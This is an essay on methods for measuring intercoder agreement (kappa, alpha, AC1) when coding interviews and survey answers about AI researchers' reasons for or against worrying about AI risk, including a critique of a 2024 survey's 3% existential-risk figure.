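A team can meaningfully compare two people's codes only if both people coded the same passages. In the think-tank study, one coder tended to mark a single paragraph, while the other gave the same code to that paragraph and the two or three before it, for context, so they seemed to disagree even though they agreed about the meaning. To solve this, the lead researcher coded each test transcript first and put brackets around every codable passage. She or he then deleted the codes and gave the transcript, with only the brackets, to the assistant, who coded the same passages.

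The brackets show the second coder where to look, so if the first coder overlooked a passage, the second will probably not code it either, and the omission will never show up as a disagreement. Campbell and his co-authors acknowledge this problem but doubt that it mattered much in their case, because their coders had mostly differed over how much text to mark. A new study could check for it simply by giving the second coder some pages without brackets and seeing what they find.

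In *Intercoder Reliability for Validating Conclusions Drawn from Open-Ended Interview Data*, Kurasaki (2000) let the coders choose their own passages. Three of them coded twenty pages from interviews with Japanese Americans about their identity. Kurasaki then picked ten random lines on each page and compared the codes within five lines of each. This allows for differences in passage length, but it also makes agreement easier to reach. Ten windows of eleven lines add up to 110 lines, more than most pages hold, so the windows overlap and cover much of the page. In an interview about AI risk, a person can make a claim and take it back within five lines, and a coder who marked the claim would match one who marked the retraction.

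When coding interviews with teachers, DeCuir-Gunby and colleagues found that single lines often meant little by themselves and that a paragraph could hold several themes. So they gave a passage its own code when it would still make sense outside the interview. That rule would work poorly for Gates's transcripts, where "I completely agree" makes sense only alongside the argument it responds to.

If the interviewer argues back, one coding unit can be everything the interviewee says between one question or argument from the interviewer and the next, ignoring interruptions such as "mm-hm". Two strangers could apply this rule with little judgement, and everything in a unit would respond to the same question or argument. Long answers will contain several reasons, so coders must be able to give a unit several codes. If the study reports how many people gave each reason, small differences in where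 coders draw the boundaries will hardly affect the result, since each person counts once per reason however much text the coder marks.

### Published lists of objections

A team can take some of its codes from existing lists as well as from its own transcripts. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three objections from editorials, blog posts and interviews. The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, for instance by letting technology executives dominate policy debates. The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, so it is enough to tackle those failings. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, from declining to build it to switching it off.

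These overlap surprisingly little with the common objections from the 2022 interviews.

| Objection | Common in the 2022 interviews | Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal AI development will solve alignment | Yes | No |
| Alignment need not be perfect | Yes | No |
| People or other AI systems will monitor the AI | Yes | Partly, under Checkpoints |
| The real danger comes from human failings | Partly, as a worry about misuse | Yes |
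| Talk of extinction distracts from present harm | Not listed | Yes |

Part of the gap arises because the 2022 objections came from machine-learning researchers replying to a technical argument, while the others came from public debate. Timing also contributed, because the articles behind the Distraction Argument appeared in 2023 and 2024, when extinction was in the news. People talked about extinction much less in early 2022, so a codebook drawn only from Gates's transcripts could easily lack a code for an objection that became common a year later.

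The published list is better at showing the parts of an argument. "People will stay in control" can refer to checkpoints before a superintelligence exists or after, and Swoboda and colleagues separate the two. They think the later checkpoints are weak, because a superintelligence could probably find its own resources and manipulate people. That objection applies to a researcher who says "we'll pull the plug" but not to one who says "we just won't build it", so a codebook could give the two answers separate codes.

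Reconstructed arguments can be tidier than anyone's actual view. Swoboda and colleagues say that they do not attribute the full arguments to particular people, care more about a clear argument than about the exact meaning of their sources, and do not claim that their list is complete. If a coder labels "I worry more about what governments will do with them" as "Distraction", the coder attributes a claim to the speaker that the speaker never made. The speaker is comparing misuse with another danger, while the Distraction Argument is about the effects of public debate. A person could accept that argument and still think the risk of extinction is quite high.

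Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, has also published a taxonomy of objections. If a team takes its definitions from a list written by an opponent of the views on it, the team should first check that people who hold those views would accept the wording.

DeCuir-Gunby and her co-authors took ten of their 18 final codes from theory and eight from their interviews. One of the eight began with a teacher who said some topics were hard to teach. This did not fit the existing code for teaching strategies, so when the researchers found the same difficulty in other interviews, they made a new code for it. A study of AI risk could likewise start with codes for the published objections, then add codes for any reasons its interviewees give that fit none of them.

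### Drafting, testing and freezing

The first draft of a codebook should come from a handful of transcripts. Kurasaki's team worked together to write short notes in the margins of five interviews, and Kurasaki annotated the other fifteen alone. They sorted the notes into 29 categories and merged these into 18. Coders often notice problems that the codebook's writers missed. During training, Kurasaki's coders asked to delete one category that duplicated another and to rename "social consciousness" to "orientation toward promoting racial tolerance", which they found more accurate.

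Next, at least two people code the same transcript separately, compare the results, discuss the differences and revise the entries. Campbell and colleagues used a new transcript for each trial and needed eleven, about a tenth of their material. They counted the cases in which at least one of the two coders had used a code on a passage. In the end, both had used it in 54% of these cases, or 65% for the nine broadest codes, and further revision did not help. (Agreement by chance complicates such figures, and "Measuring whether coders agree" explains how.)

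The two coders then discussed their differences and settled 91% of them, which raised their agreement from 54% to 96%. Two strangers using the same codebook without talking would be more likely to agree about 54% of the time, or less if they knew less about the subject, so the 96% doesn't measure the codebook itself. One coder was the lead researcher and the other was an undergraduate he had hired, who gave way in 69% of the cases they settled. The authors thought this reflected knowledge more than rank, noting that the researcher gave way in the other 31%, but they admitted that nobody can be sure.

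Discussion can also leave rules unwritten, so that only the coders know them. In the teachers' study, six assistants spent 24 hours in meetings about the codes and practised with the revised definitions until they agreed completely. That helps the team code consistently. To find out whether an outsider could get the same results from the written codebook, a team has to give it to one.

Agreement is also too high when a team measures it on the transcripts it used to draft the codebook. The team wrote the definitions to fit those passages, took its examples from them, and added exceptions to settle disagreements about them. The coders may also remember what they decided. Kurasaki tested agreement on pages from the same twenty interviews that had produced the codebook, and two of the three coders had helped to write it. The reported average agreement was 0.90, with more than 0.80 for fifteen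 of the seventeen codes. These figures show that people who knew the material well could apply the codes consistently, but not how well the codes would work on new interviews.

Using a new transcript for every trial removes most of this problem, but teams usually stop revising when they get a good score, and some good scores are luck. Suppose two coders would agree on 70% of cases in the long run, and each trial has 40 cases. They have about an 11% chance of reaching 80% agreement in any one trial. Over eight trials, as many rounds as one study by Hruschka and colleagues (2004) took, they have about a 61% chance of reaching it at least once, even if the revisions don't improve agreement at all.

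The team should stop changing the codebook and then test it once on transcripts that nobody has used. With the 83 transcripts from 2022, it could draft on ten, revise in eight rounds of three, and set aside two batches of fifteen for testing. It would need the second batch if the first test went badly, because transcripts that have led to a revision can no longer serve as a test. After a successful test, the team codes all 83 from the beginning, because its early codes followed rules that have since changed. DeCuir-Gunby and her co-authors found that coding took one and a half to two times the length of an interview. At an average of 50 minutes, the 83 interviews would take each coder roughly 104 to 138 hours.

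A batch of fifteen transcripts is too small to show whether coders can recognise a rare remark. For example, if one researcher in five says that companies must fix the problem to sell their products, the batch will contain about three who say it. The team could use the old tags to choose extra transcripts that probably contain the remark, and mix them with others so that the coders don't learn to expect it. The extra transcripts can help test agreement between coders, but they can't be used to estimate how common the view is.

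New ideas will still turn up after the freeze. Campbell and colleagues suggest recording them in memos beside the passages instead of changing the codes, which preserves the tested codebook and builds a list of candidates for the next one. If the final test shows that outside coders cannot tell "Early failures show the fix" from "Testing will catch it", the team can merge the two codes and report only that people expected to find the faults in time. Coders would apply the merged code more consistently, but it would combine researchers who trust a check before release with researchers who expect a failure after release.

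## Measuring whether coders agree

Suppose two coders separately read the same 100 answers and decide whether the code "Companies must fix it to sell it" applies to each one. The simplest check is percent agreement, the share of answers on which they made the same decision. Here are two invented results, one from a study in which few people mention commercial pressure and one in which half do.

| | Both apply the code | Only coder A | Only coder B | Neither | Percent agreement |
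|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 94 | 96% |
| Common code | 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

Percent agreement is the same in both rows, but the coders did much better on the common code. Coder A applied it to 50 answers, and coder B applied it to 48 of those. Coder A applied the rare code to 4 answers, and B applied it to only 2 of those. Most of their agreement on the rare code comes from answers that have nothing to do with companies. If B had never used the rare code, they would still have agreed on 96 answers.

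Two coders in *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* agreed 97.85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.41.

### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what coders would reach by assigning codes at random at a given rate. The usual formula is:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

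A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative score means less than that. Chance agreement is the hard part to estimate, and statisticians have used very different methods.

Jacob Cohen, who proposed kappa in 1960, imagined coders who apply a code at random, each at their own usual rate. Both coders apply the rare code to 4% of answers. At random, they would both apply it to 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of answers and both withhold it from 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so chance agreement is 92.32%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or 0.48. For the common code, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.92.

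Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (Klaus Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*). The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from both coders' pooled labels. For the rare code, the pool holds 8 "yes" labels and 192 "no" labels, so two random labels differ 7.72% of the time. The coders differed on 4% of answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0772, again 0.48. For the common code it is 0.92. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095.

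Kappa and alpha can differ when one coder uses a code more often than the other. If A alone had applied the rare code to all four of the disputed answers, A would have used it three times as often as B. Kappa would still rise slightly, from 0.479 to 0.485, because coders with different rates agree less by chance. Alpha would stay the same, because it pools both coders' labels and the pooled labels would not change. Alpha also works with any number of coders, with missing labels, and with ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. That makes it convenient for a team of three who each code only some of the transcripts.

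Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that coders know the right label for most answers and guess only on the rest, rather than that every decision could be random. When at least one coder guesses, they match half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels split. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of answers to which the coders apply the code. It equals 1 when p is one half and is close to 0 when the code is very rare or nearly universal. Chance agreement is half of that, or 2p(1 − p). For the rare code, this gives estimates of 15.4% of answers for guessing and 7.7% for chance agreement. The resulting statistic, AC1, is (0.96 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768), or 0.96.

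| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement, Cohen | 92.3% | 50% |
| Chance agreement, Gwet | 7.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Alpha | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

For more than two coders, many teams use Fleiss' kappa. For each answer, they calculate the share of coder pairs that agree. If two of three coders apply the code, one of the three pairs agrees, so the share is one third. The average over all answers is the observed agreement. To get chance agreement, they pool everyone's labels, square each category's share and add the squares. Gwet points out that, despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends an older statistic, William Scott's pi, which pools two coders' labels much as alpha does.

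### The dispute over rare codes

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described tables in which coders agree on nearly everything but kappa is low. Gwet gives an example in which two raters each marked 125 people plus or minus. Both marked 118 people plus, and they split on the other 7. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet thinks such low values are hard to justify and prefers AC1, which is 0.94 here. But the raters gave seven minuses in total and never both gave one to the same person. If the study's purpose was to find the people who deserve a minus, −0.03 fairly describes how well they did.

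Gwet also simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time, for a trait that 95% of people had. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the "true" reliability, while AC1 was off by less than 1%. The simulation is not a fully independent test of AC1, because Gwet defined true reliability using the same model of guessing that AC1 is based on. That model assumes that every rating that is not a guess is correct, so it leaves out a coder who confidently misses every indirect mention of commercial pressure.

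The same paper contains a formula that explains much of the dispute. Suppose two coders each label correctly about 95% of the answers that contain a certain reason and about 95% of those that don't, and their errors are independent. If half the answers contain the reason, their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% do, it is 0.45. The coders are as good as before, but their labels are much worse. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 contain the reason, and a coder will find about 47 of those and wrongly mark about 47 others, so about half of the answers the coder marks don't contain the reason.

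So it matters whether the statistic is meant to describe the coders or the data. For Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, reliability is the ability to rely on the data that coders produce. Feng and Zhao (2016) reply in *Do Not Force Agreement* that they care about the coders' ability to give consistent results. They add that chance agreement should rise as a task gets harder, because people guess more, but in their experiments alpha's estimate of it fell. According to them, Krippendorff objects that AC1 corrects for chance only when expected agreement equals expected disagreement, which for a yes-or-no code means that half the answers are yes. They report that he also argues that data need enough variation before anyone can judge their reliability. They answer that the paradox remains even when the data pass his own test for sufficient variation.

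Researchers still disagree about which measure of agreement to use. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), kappa and alpha still dominate, but complaints about both have grown since 2013. Xie (2013) and others prefer AC1 for yes-or-no data.

A study that counts reasons for or against worrying about AI needs usable labels, so kappa or alpha suits it better than AC1, which can be high even when two coders never apply a code to the same answer. If coder A applies a code to 4 answers out of 100 and coder B never applies it, kappa is 0 and alpha is slightly negative, but AC1 is 0.96.

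Whichever statistic a team chooses, it should also report positive agreement on each code. This is twice the number of answers to which both coders applied the code, divided by the total number of times the two coders used it. For the rare code this is 4 out of 8, or 50%, and for the common one 96 out of 100. When one coder applied the rare code, the other did so half the time, which is easier to grasp than a kappa of 0.48. Agreement on not applying the rare code is 98%. Feinstein and Cicchetti recommended reporting both figures because a single number hides the contrast. Positive agreement doesn't allow for chance, but this hardly matters with a rare code. Coders who applied a code at random would have a positive agreement of about 4% if they each applied it to 4% of answers, and about 50% if they each applied it to half.

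The 54% agreement in the think-tank interviews excludes passages that neither coder marked, so obvious "no" decisions could not inflate it. It corresponds to a positive agreement of 70%. Chance alone would have produced about 2% agreement on a code that each coder used on 4% of passages, but 33% on a code that each used on half of them, so 54% is stronger evidence of agreement for rare codes than for common ones.

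### Many codes, few answers

When an answer can carry several codes, the coders make a separate yes-or-no decision for each, so a team with twenty codes has twenty tables like the ones above. Combining tables can hide low agreement on a single code. If the team adds the rare and common tables together, kappa for the combined 200 decisions is 0.90, even though one of the two codes scored 0.48. The team should therefore report agreement for every code whose count it publishes.

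An overall figure is still useful if the study relies on whole combinations of codes, for example to sort researchers into types. Two coders are much less likely to agree on a whole combination than on a single code. If they agreed 96% of the time on each of twenty codes, and their disagreements were independent, they would give exactly the same set of codes to only 44% of answers. *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (2016) proposes a version of alpha for units that carry several codes at once.

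A small sample is a bigger problem than the choice of statistic. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.92 for the rare code's kappa of 0.48, and 0.84 to almost 1 for the common code's kappa. If the team dropped one of the two answers on which both coders found the rare code, its kappa would fall to 0.31. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the rare code's interval would shrink to between 0.34 and 0.62.

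Even these intervals can be too narrow. In Gwet's simulation with 20 people, the formula gave a variance for kappa of about 3%, but the true variance was 15%. The intervals should have been more than twice as wide. For alpha, teams usually resample their answers at random many times and measure how much alpha varies. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient*, found that a jackknife, which leaves out one unit at a time, gave much better intervals.

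Adding transcripts that probably contain a rare remark also raises kappa. Coders who are right 95% of the time would score 0.81 on a test batch in which half the answers contain the remark, but 0.45 on the full set if only 5% do. The team can use the extra transcripts to learn how many real cases its coders miss, but it shouldn't present 0.81 as the reliability of its data.

### Thresholds and discussions

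The best-known scale for judging whether a score is good enough comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Douglas Altman later adapted it, and *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers his "very good" for the top band because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, point out that Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". Researchers had cited the scale about 46,000 times by 2019. For alpha, Krippendorff's customary minimum is 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

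Other authors have used different thresholds. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, cites a recommendation of 90% raw agreement, a published study that had less than 80%, and a judgement that any kappa below 0.90 is a problem. The team required 0.90 for its 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for its 220 narrower ones, because it feared that insisting on very high agreement would make the codes less valid.

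A threshold also means little unless the team names the statistic. Agreement on the rare code is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, and the confidence interval for kappa runs from "slight" to "almost perfect". It makes more sense to ask how far coding errors could shift the result the team wants to publish.

Many teams discuss their disagreements until they settle them. In *Placement educators’ perspectives of international social work students’ sociopragmatic communication skills*, two coders agreed on 55% to 75% of 20 quotes in the first round, depending on the level of coding, and on 100% after discussion. A team should calculate agreement from the labels coders gave separately, before discussion, as Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* advises.

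The final data can still use the labels the coders settled on after discussion, which are often better. But teams frequently have two people code a fifth of the material and one person code the rest. Discussion then corrects mistakes only in that fifth, and the remaining labels are as unreliable as before.

### How coding errors change a percentage

The effect of errors on a percentage depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of answers containing a reason that a coder labels correctly. Specificity is the share of answers without the reason that the coder correctly leaves alone. The reported percentage is then:

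true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

For a coder with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, this gives:

| True share | Correctly found | Wrongly added | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 1.5% | 41.5% |

The rare reason looks nearly twice as common as it is, and the most common reason looks rarer than it is. The rare reason is inflated because the coder has so many chances to add it by mistake. The reason in the bottom row is actually about 17 times as common as the one in the top row, but by the coder's figures it is only about 8 times as common.

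With the same coder, a reported 3% would be compatible with nobody having given the reason, since the coder would assign the code to 3% of the answers by mistake. If specificity were 99%, the true share would be about 2.5%. If it were 99.5% but the coder found only 60% of real cases, the true share would be 4.2%. The same uncertainty applies to the 3% for existential risk in "One open question put to more than 4,000 researchers". A large sample does not reduce coding error. With 4,000 answers, chance variation around a reported 5.3% is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, but the coding error in the table is 2.3 points.

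Two such coders, with independent errors and a true share of 3%, would agree on 93% of answers. Their kappa would be 0.34 and their positive agreement 38%. Both would report 5.3%, so averaging their results would not help. Counting only the answers that both labelled would give 2.0%, which is too low. But if they discussed every answer that only one had labelled, and always reached the right decision, they would report just under 3.0%. They would need to discuss fewer than 7% of the answers, which is little work for such a large improvement, although real discussions don't always reach the right decision.

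Coding errors also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 10% of academics and 20% of company researchers mention commercial pressure. The coder in the table would report 10.7% and 18.4%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to less than 8 but keeps company researchers ahead. If coders know who is speaking, they can create a gap where there is none. Suppose 15% of each group mentions commercial pressure, but the coder expects it from company researchers and reads their answers generously, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The coder reads academics' answers more strictly, with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The reported shares would be 17.8% for company researchers and 11.4% for academics. The taggers in the 2022 interviews could see the whole conversation, so their comparisons between groups could contain this kind of error.

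Agreement statistics don't detect errors that both coders make, whether the coders are people or language models ("Language models that extract arguments from podcast interviews" and "When the research team has a view of its own" discuss such cases). To estimate the coders' sensitivity and specificity, a team needs a trusted set of labels. These could come from a panel with different views on AI risk that labels a random batch of answers with the speakers' identities removed. The batch has to include answers that the coders didn't give the code, or the team can't find the cases they missed.

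### The objection that agreement is the wrong goal

Some researchers think that measuring agreement between coders is based on a misunderstanding of interviews. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published the standard guide to thematic analysis, the search for patterns of meaning in material such as interviews, in 2006. According to a reading list from Virginia Tech, they named their own approach reflexive thematic analysis in 2019 to separate it from methods that rely on agreement between coders. In the reflexive approach, an analyst develops themes through interpretation, by reading closely, drawing on what they know, and examining how their own position affects what they notice. Two careful analysts therefore won't necessarily find the same themes in a transcript.

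On this view, high agreement may show only that a team has trained its coders to read the same way. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* reports a similar criticism, that agreement statistics put too much weight on coders' learned ability to apply codes and too little on whether the codes capture what is going on. Trying to raise agreement can also make the codes shallower. Two strangers can agree more easily on whether someone used the word "profit" than on whether that person trusts companies, though the second may be more interesting.

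In the 2022 interviews, the neuroscientist said, "I certainly wouldn't do this". An analyst might read this both as an objection to the argument and as a scientist distinguishing their own work from what companies do. A rule that forced coders to choose one reading would discard the other, which is the loss the critics fear. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some texts are ambiguous enough for coders to disagree validly, so low agreement doesn't always mean that a coder made a mistake.

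In 2020, O'Connor and Joffe replied to the critics that a team can compare its coders without believing in one true reading, because the comparison makes people explain their interpretations to each other and makes the analysis easier for outsiders to follow. The precision-teaching team with the kappa of 0.41 followed this approach, using its statistics mainly to start discussions. Other teams get the same benefit without a statistic. In *Pharmacists’ Perspectives on Functional Medication-Use Challenges and Potential Adaptations*, two researchers coded separately so that more than one interpretation would come up, and the team kept the differing views.

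McDonald and colleagues think the decision to use agreement statistics should depend on the study's purpose. They see a strong case for the statistics when findings depend on how often something occurs, and think they may also help when a study compares how common two topics are. The statistics are also useful when coders divide the material between them. McDonald and colleagues see little use for them when codes are only a step towards a theory, or when one researcher has spent years in the setting. They also suggest that one coder is probably enough for yes-or-no coding. That was reasonable in their own study, where they mostly checked whether papers mentioned certain methods. It would be a mistake for the yes-or-no code "accepts the alignment argument", because at least 18 of the 95 people in the 2022 interviews fell on both sides.

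Braun and Clarke argue convincingly that not every interview study needs to report a kappa, but their objection doesn't exempt studies that publish percentages. Someone who writes that 30% of researchers trust testing is assuming that another person could count "trusts testing" too, and should show that another person gets roughly the same number.

Researchers often mix the two approaches without saying why. McDonald and colleagues found agreement statistics in 32 of 251 papers from two computing conferences between 2016 and 2018, and in only 16 of the 179 that used interviews. Six of the 32 gave only a simple percentage. *The use of intercoder reliability in qualitative interview data analysis*, a review of 103 interview papers from science-education journals in 2019, also called for more transparent reporting. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined 919 publications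 that had cited the 2019 guidelines. They repeatedly found papers that combined a commitment to interpretation with expectations about agreement and validation. They would rather see authors explain how they reached their understanding than add "pseudo-quantitative coding practices".

### Which claims about AI researchers need it

The same set of interviews can support claims that need agreement statistics and claims that don't.

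| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some researchers think companies will have to solve alignment to sell their products | A clear quotation, with enough context to check it |
| "We'll test it" means different things to different researchers | Several quotations, and transcripts that others can read |
| 20% of the interviewees expect companies to solve it | Agreement on that code, and an estimate of how errors affect the 20% |
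| More people trust testing than expect companies to solve it | Agreement on both codes |
| Academics mention commercial pressure less often than company researchers | Agreement within each group, from coders who don't know which group the speaker belongs to |

Claims that rest on interpretation can be checked in another way. *Collaborative coding in inductive content analysis* describes Ahuvia's distinction between content analysis that produces counts, which requires agreement statistics, and interpretive analysis, which can rely on "public justifiability". The analyst publishes the texts along with the interpretations, and readers judge whether the interpretations are sound. Gates's 83 public transcripts make this possible for the 2022 interviews. For example, a reader who doubts that the neuroscientist accepted the alignment argument can check the transcript at minute 24.

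Quotations cannot show that nobody gave a certain reason, and agreement statistics are little help. If neither coder ever applied the code, percent agreement is 100%, but both may have missed the same indirect remarks. Kappa is undefined in this case, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. A better test is to give a third person some of the transcripts, secretly add a few invented answers that contain the reason, and ask them to look only for that reason. If they find the invented answers and nothing else, the claim becomes much easier to believe.

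## One open question put to more than 4,000 researchers

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London sent AI researchers a questionnaire that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% of the researchers prioritized existential risk. No interviewer argued with the researchers, as Gates had done in 2022, but nobody could ask them to explain a short answer either.

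### Who answered

The team invited 99,516 authors of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal has accepted it.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

Any of the first three percentages could serve as the response rate, and a rival team criticises the lowest of them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. By any of them, more than nine in ten of the people invited never started. O'Donovan and his co-authors expect some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field.

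Differences in who chose to take part could have raised or lowered the 3% figure, which is more exactly 3.4%, or about 126 people. If researchers whose top worry is extinction were twice as likely as others to take part, the true share among those invited would be about 1.7%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 6.6%. Chance variation in a sample of this size is only about 0.6 percentage points either way.

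The 542 blank responses matter much less. *What else are you worried about?*, a study of a similar question in a social survey, found that people with more education were more likely to answer, so people who skip a question can differ from those who answer it. But even if these 542 people had named existential risk three times as often as the people who did answer, the overall figure would have risen only to 4.3%.

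### From 3,718 answers to 51 codes

The team first tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts by the words they share, but gave up on it. One researcher then read 10% of the answers and drafted 65 codes, which the team revised to 51, allowing up to three per answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers as the primary coder. She acknowledges that "subjective judgment shaped the codes and categories", but thinks the team's knowledge of debates about AI helped it notice things that software would miss.

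These were the most common codes, along with the two closest to the dispute about existential risk.

| Code | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The shares for all the codes add up to about 137% because many people named more than one thing. If every answer has at least one code, between 18% and 37% of answers have two or three. So the 3.4% is the share of people who mentioned existential risk, and it may not have been the main worry for some of them.

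The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders. The labels may still be good, but some published examples suggest a second coder would not always have chosen the same codes. The team defines malicious use as deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. The paper's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which another coder could easily call malicious. Its example of malicious use mentions armed forces and corporations, which the definition leaves out.

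Confusing those two codes with each other would hardly affect the finding about existential risk, but confusing existential risk with similar codes would. Because the existential risk code is rare, wrongly adding it to even a small share of answers would also affect the finding.

The team could still check this with little work. A second person could relabel every answer with any of the five codes in the next table (at most 446 answers), plus a random sample of the rest to look for missed cases. High agreement would show that the 3.4% doesn't depend much on who did the coding, though it would still depend on how the team defined the boundaries between its codes.

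### How the 3% depends on the codebook

Existential risk and alignment have separate codes, though many people worry about alignment because they fear permanently losing control of AI. Three other codes cover answers that could express the same fear.

| Code | Share | Running total | Example from the team's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
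| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 7.4% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not be "aligned with our interests" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 8.4% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 10.4% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety | 1.6% | 12.0% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |

The running totals are upper limits, because an answer with two of these codes counts twice. The overlap is probably small. Four codes about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and the team found that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. With a similar overlap, existential risk and alignment together would cover about 7% of answers, and all five codes in the table about 11%.

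The answer about disempowerment clearly belongs with existential risk, because it is about people losing control to AI. The answer about AGI could mean almost anything. A worry about alignment can also be modest, for example that a hiring system will follow the wrong criteria. Based only on the published examples, 4% to 8% seems a fairer estimate than 3% of the share of researchers who volunteered a worry about losing control of AI or something worse. Anyone with the full set of answers could narrow that range.

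A stricter reading could also lower the figure, because the team defined existential risk as a fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", and a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. On the other hand, the code for malicious use records who would do the harm, not how large it would be, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic would probably be counted under that code. Karanam found that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so it may not be possible to tell even from the original answers how many of them had a catastrophe in mind.

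The number of codes also affects the ranking. Karanam points out that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns. It ranked sixteenth, but if the team had merged it with alignment, the combined code would have ranked fourth or fifth, about level with jobs. Other codes could be merged too, and the four about how people use AI would together still be more than three times as common as that combined code. With 51 codes, almost any single concern looks minor. The average code applies to 2.7% of answers, and existential risk is slightly more common than that.

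### Differences between groups

The team compared how often different groups of researchers received each code.

| Worry | Groups | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Women, men | 8%, 4% |
| Existential risk or alignment | AGI is inevitable, AGI is not inevitable | 5%, 1% |
| Hype | AGI is inevitable, AGI is not inevitable | 2%, 10% |
| Privacy | AGI is inevitable, AGI is not inevitable | 5%, 2% |
| Hype | Companies, universities | 7%, 4% |
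| Jobs | Companies, universities | 9%, 7% |
| Environment | Companies, universities | 0%, 2% |

The paper gives one pair of figures for existential risk and alignment, but the figures probably apply to each code separately, since the two codes together cover about 7% of all answers.

The team used z-tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With five sets of variables and 51 codes, there were at least 255 comparisons, and about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The team doesn't mention correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by that number, which gives about 0.0002.

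The link between expecting AGI and worrying about existential risk passes even this strict test. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable and a quarter did not, and in groups that large, chance would almost never produce a gap as wide as 5% versus 1%. The link also makes sense, because someone who thinks AGI may never arrive has little reason to fear it. The gap on jobs is much weaker. More than 75% of the respondents worked in universities, so the company group is fairly small, and a two-point difference would fail the corrected test even if rounding made it look smaller than it was.

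Three of the gaps, on privacy, hype (between companies and universities) and the environment, have the same p-value, 0.00002. Three different comparisons would rarely produce identical p-values, so the number may be a cut-off. Dividing 0.001 by 51 codes gives about 0.00002. If that is where the number comes from, the team did correct for its many tests, at least in part, but left this out of the paper, and these three gaps are probably real too. The team could settle this by publishing the full list of tests.

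### The case that researchers see AI as normal

O'Donovan and his co-authors conclude that AI researchers' views are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests. They take the word from *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which places AI alongside electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed society, but people didn't treat them as a separate species that might take over.

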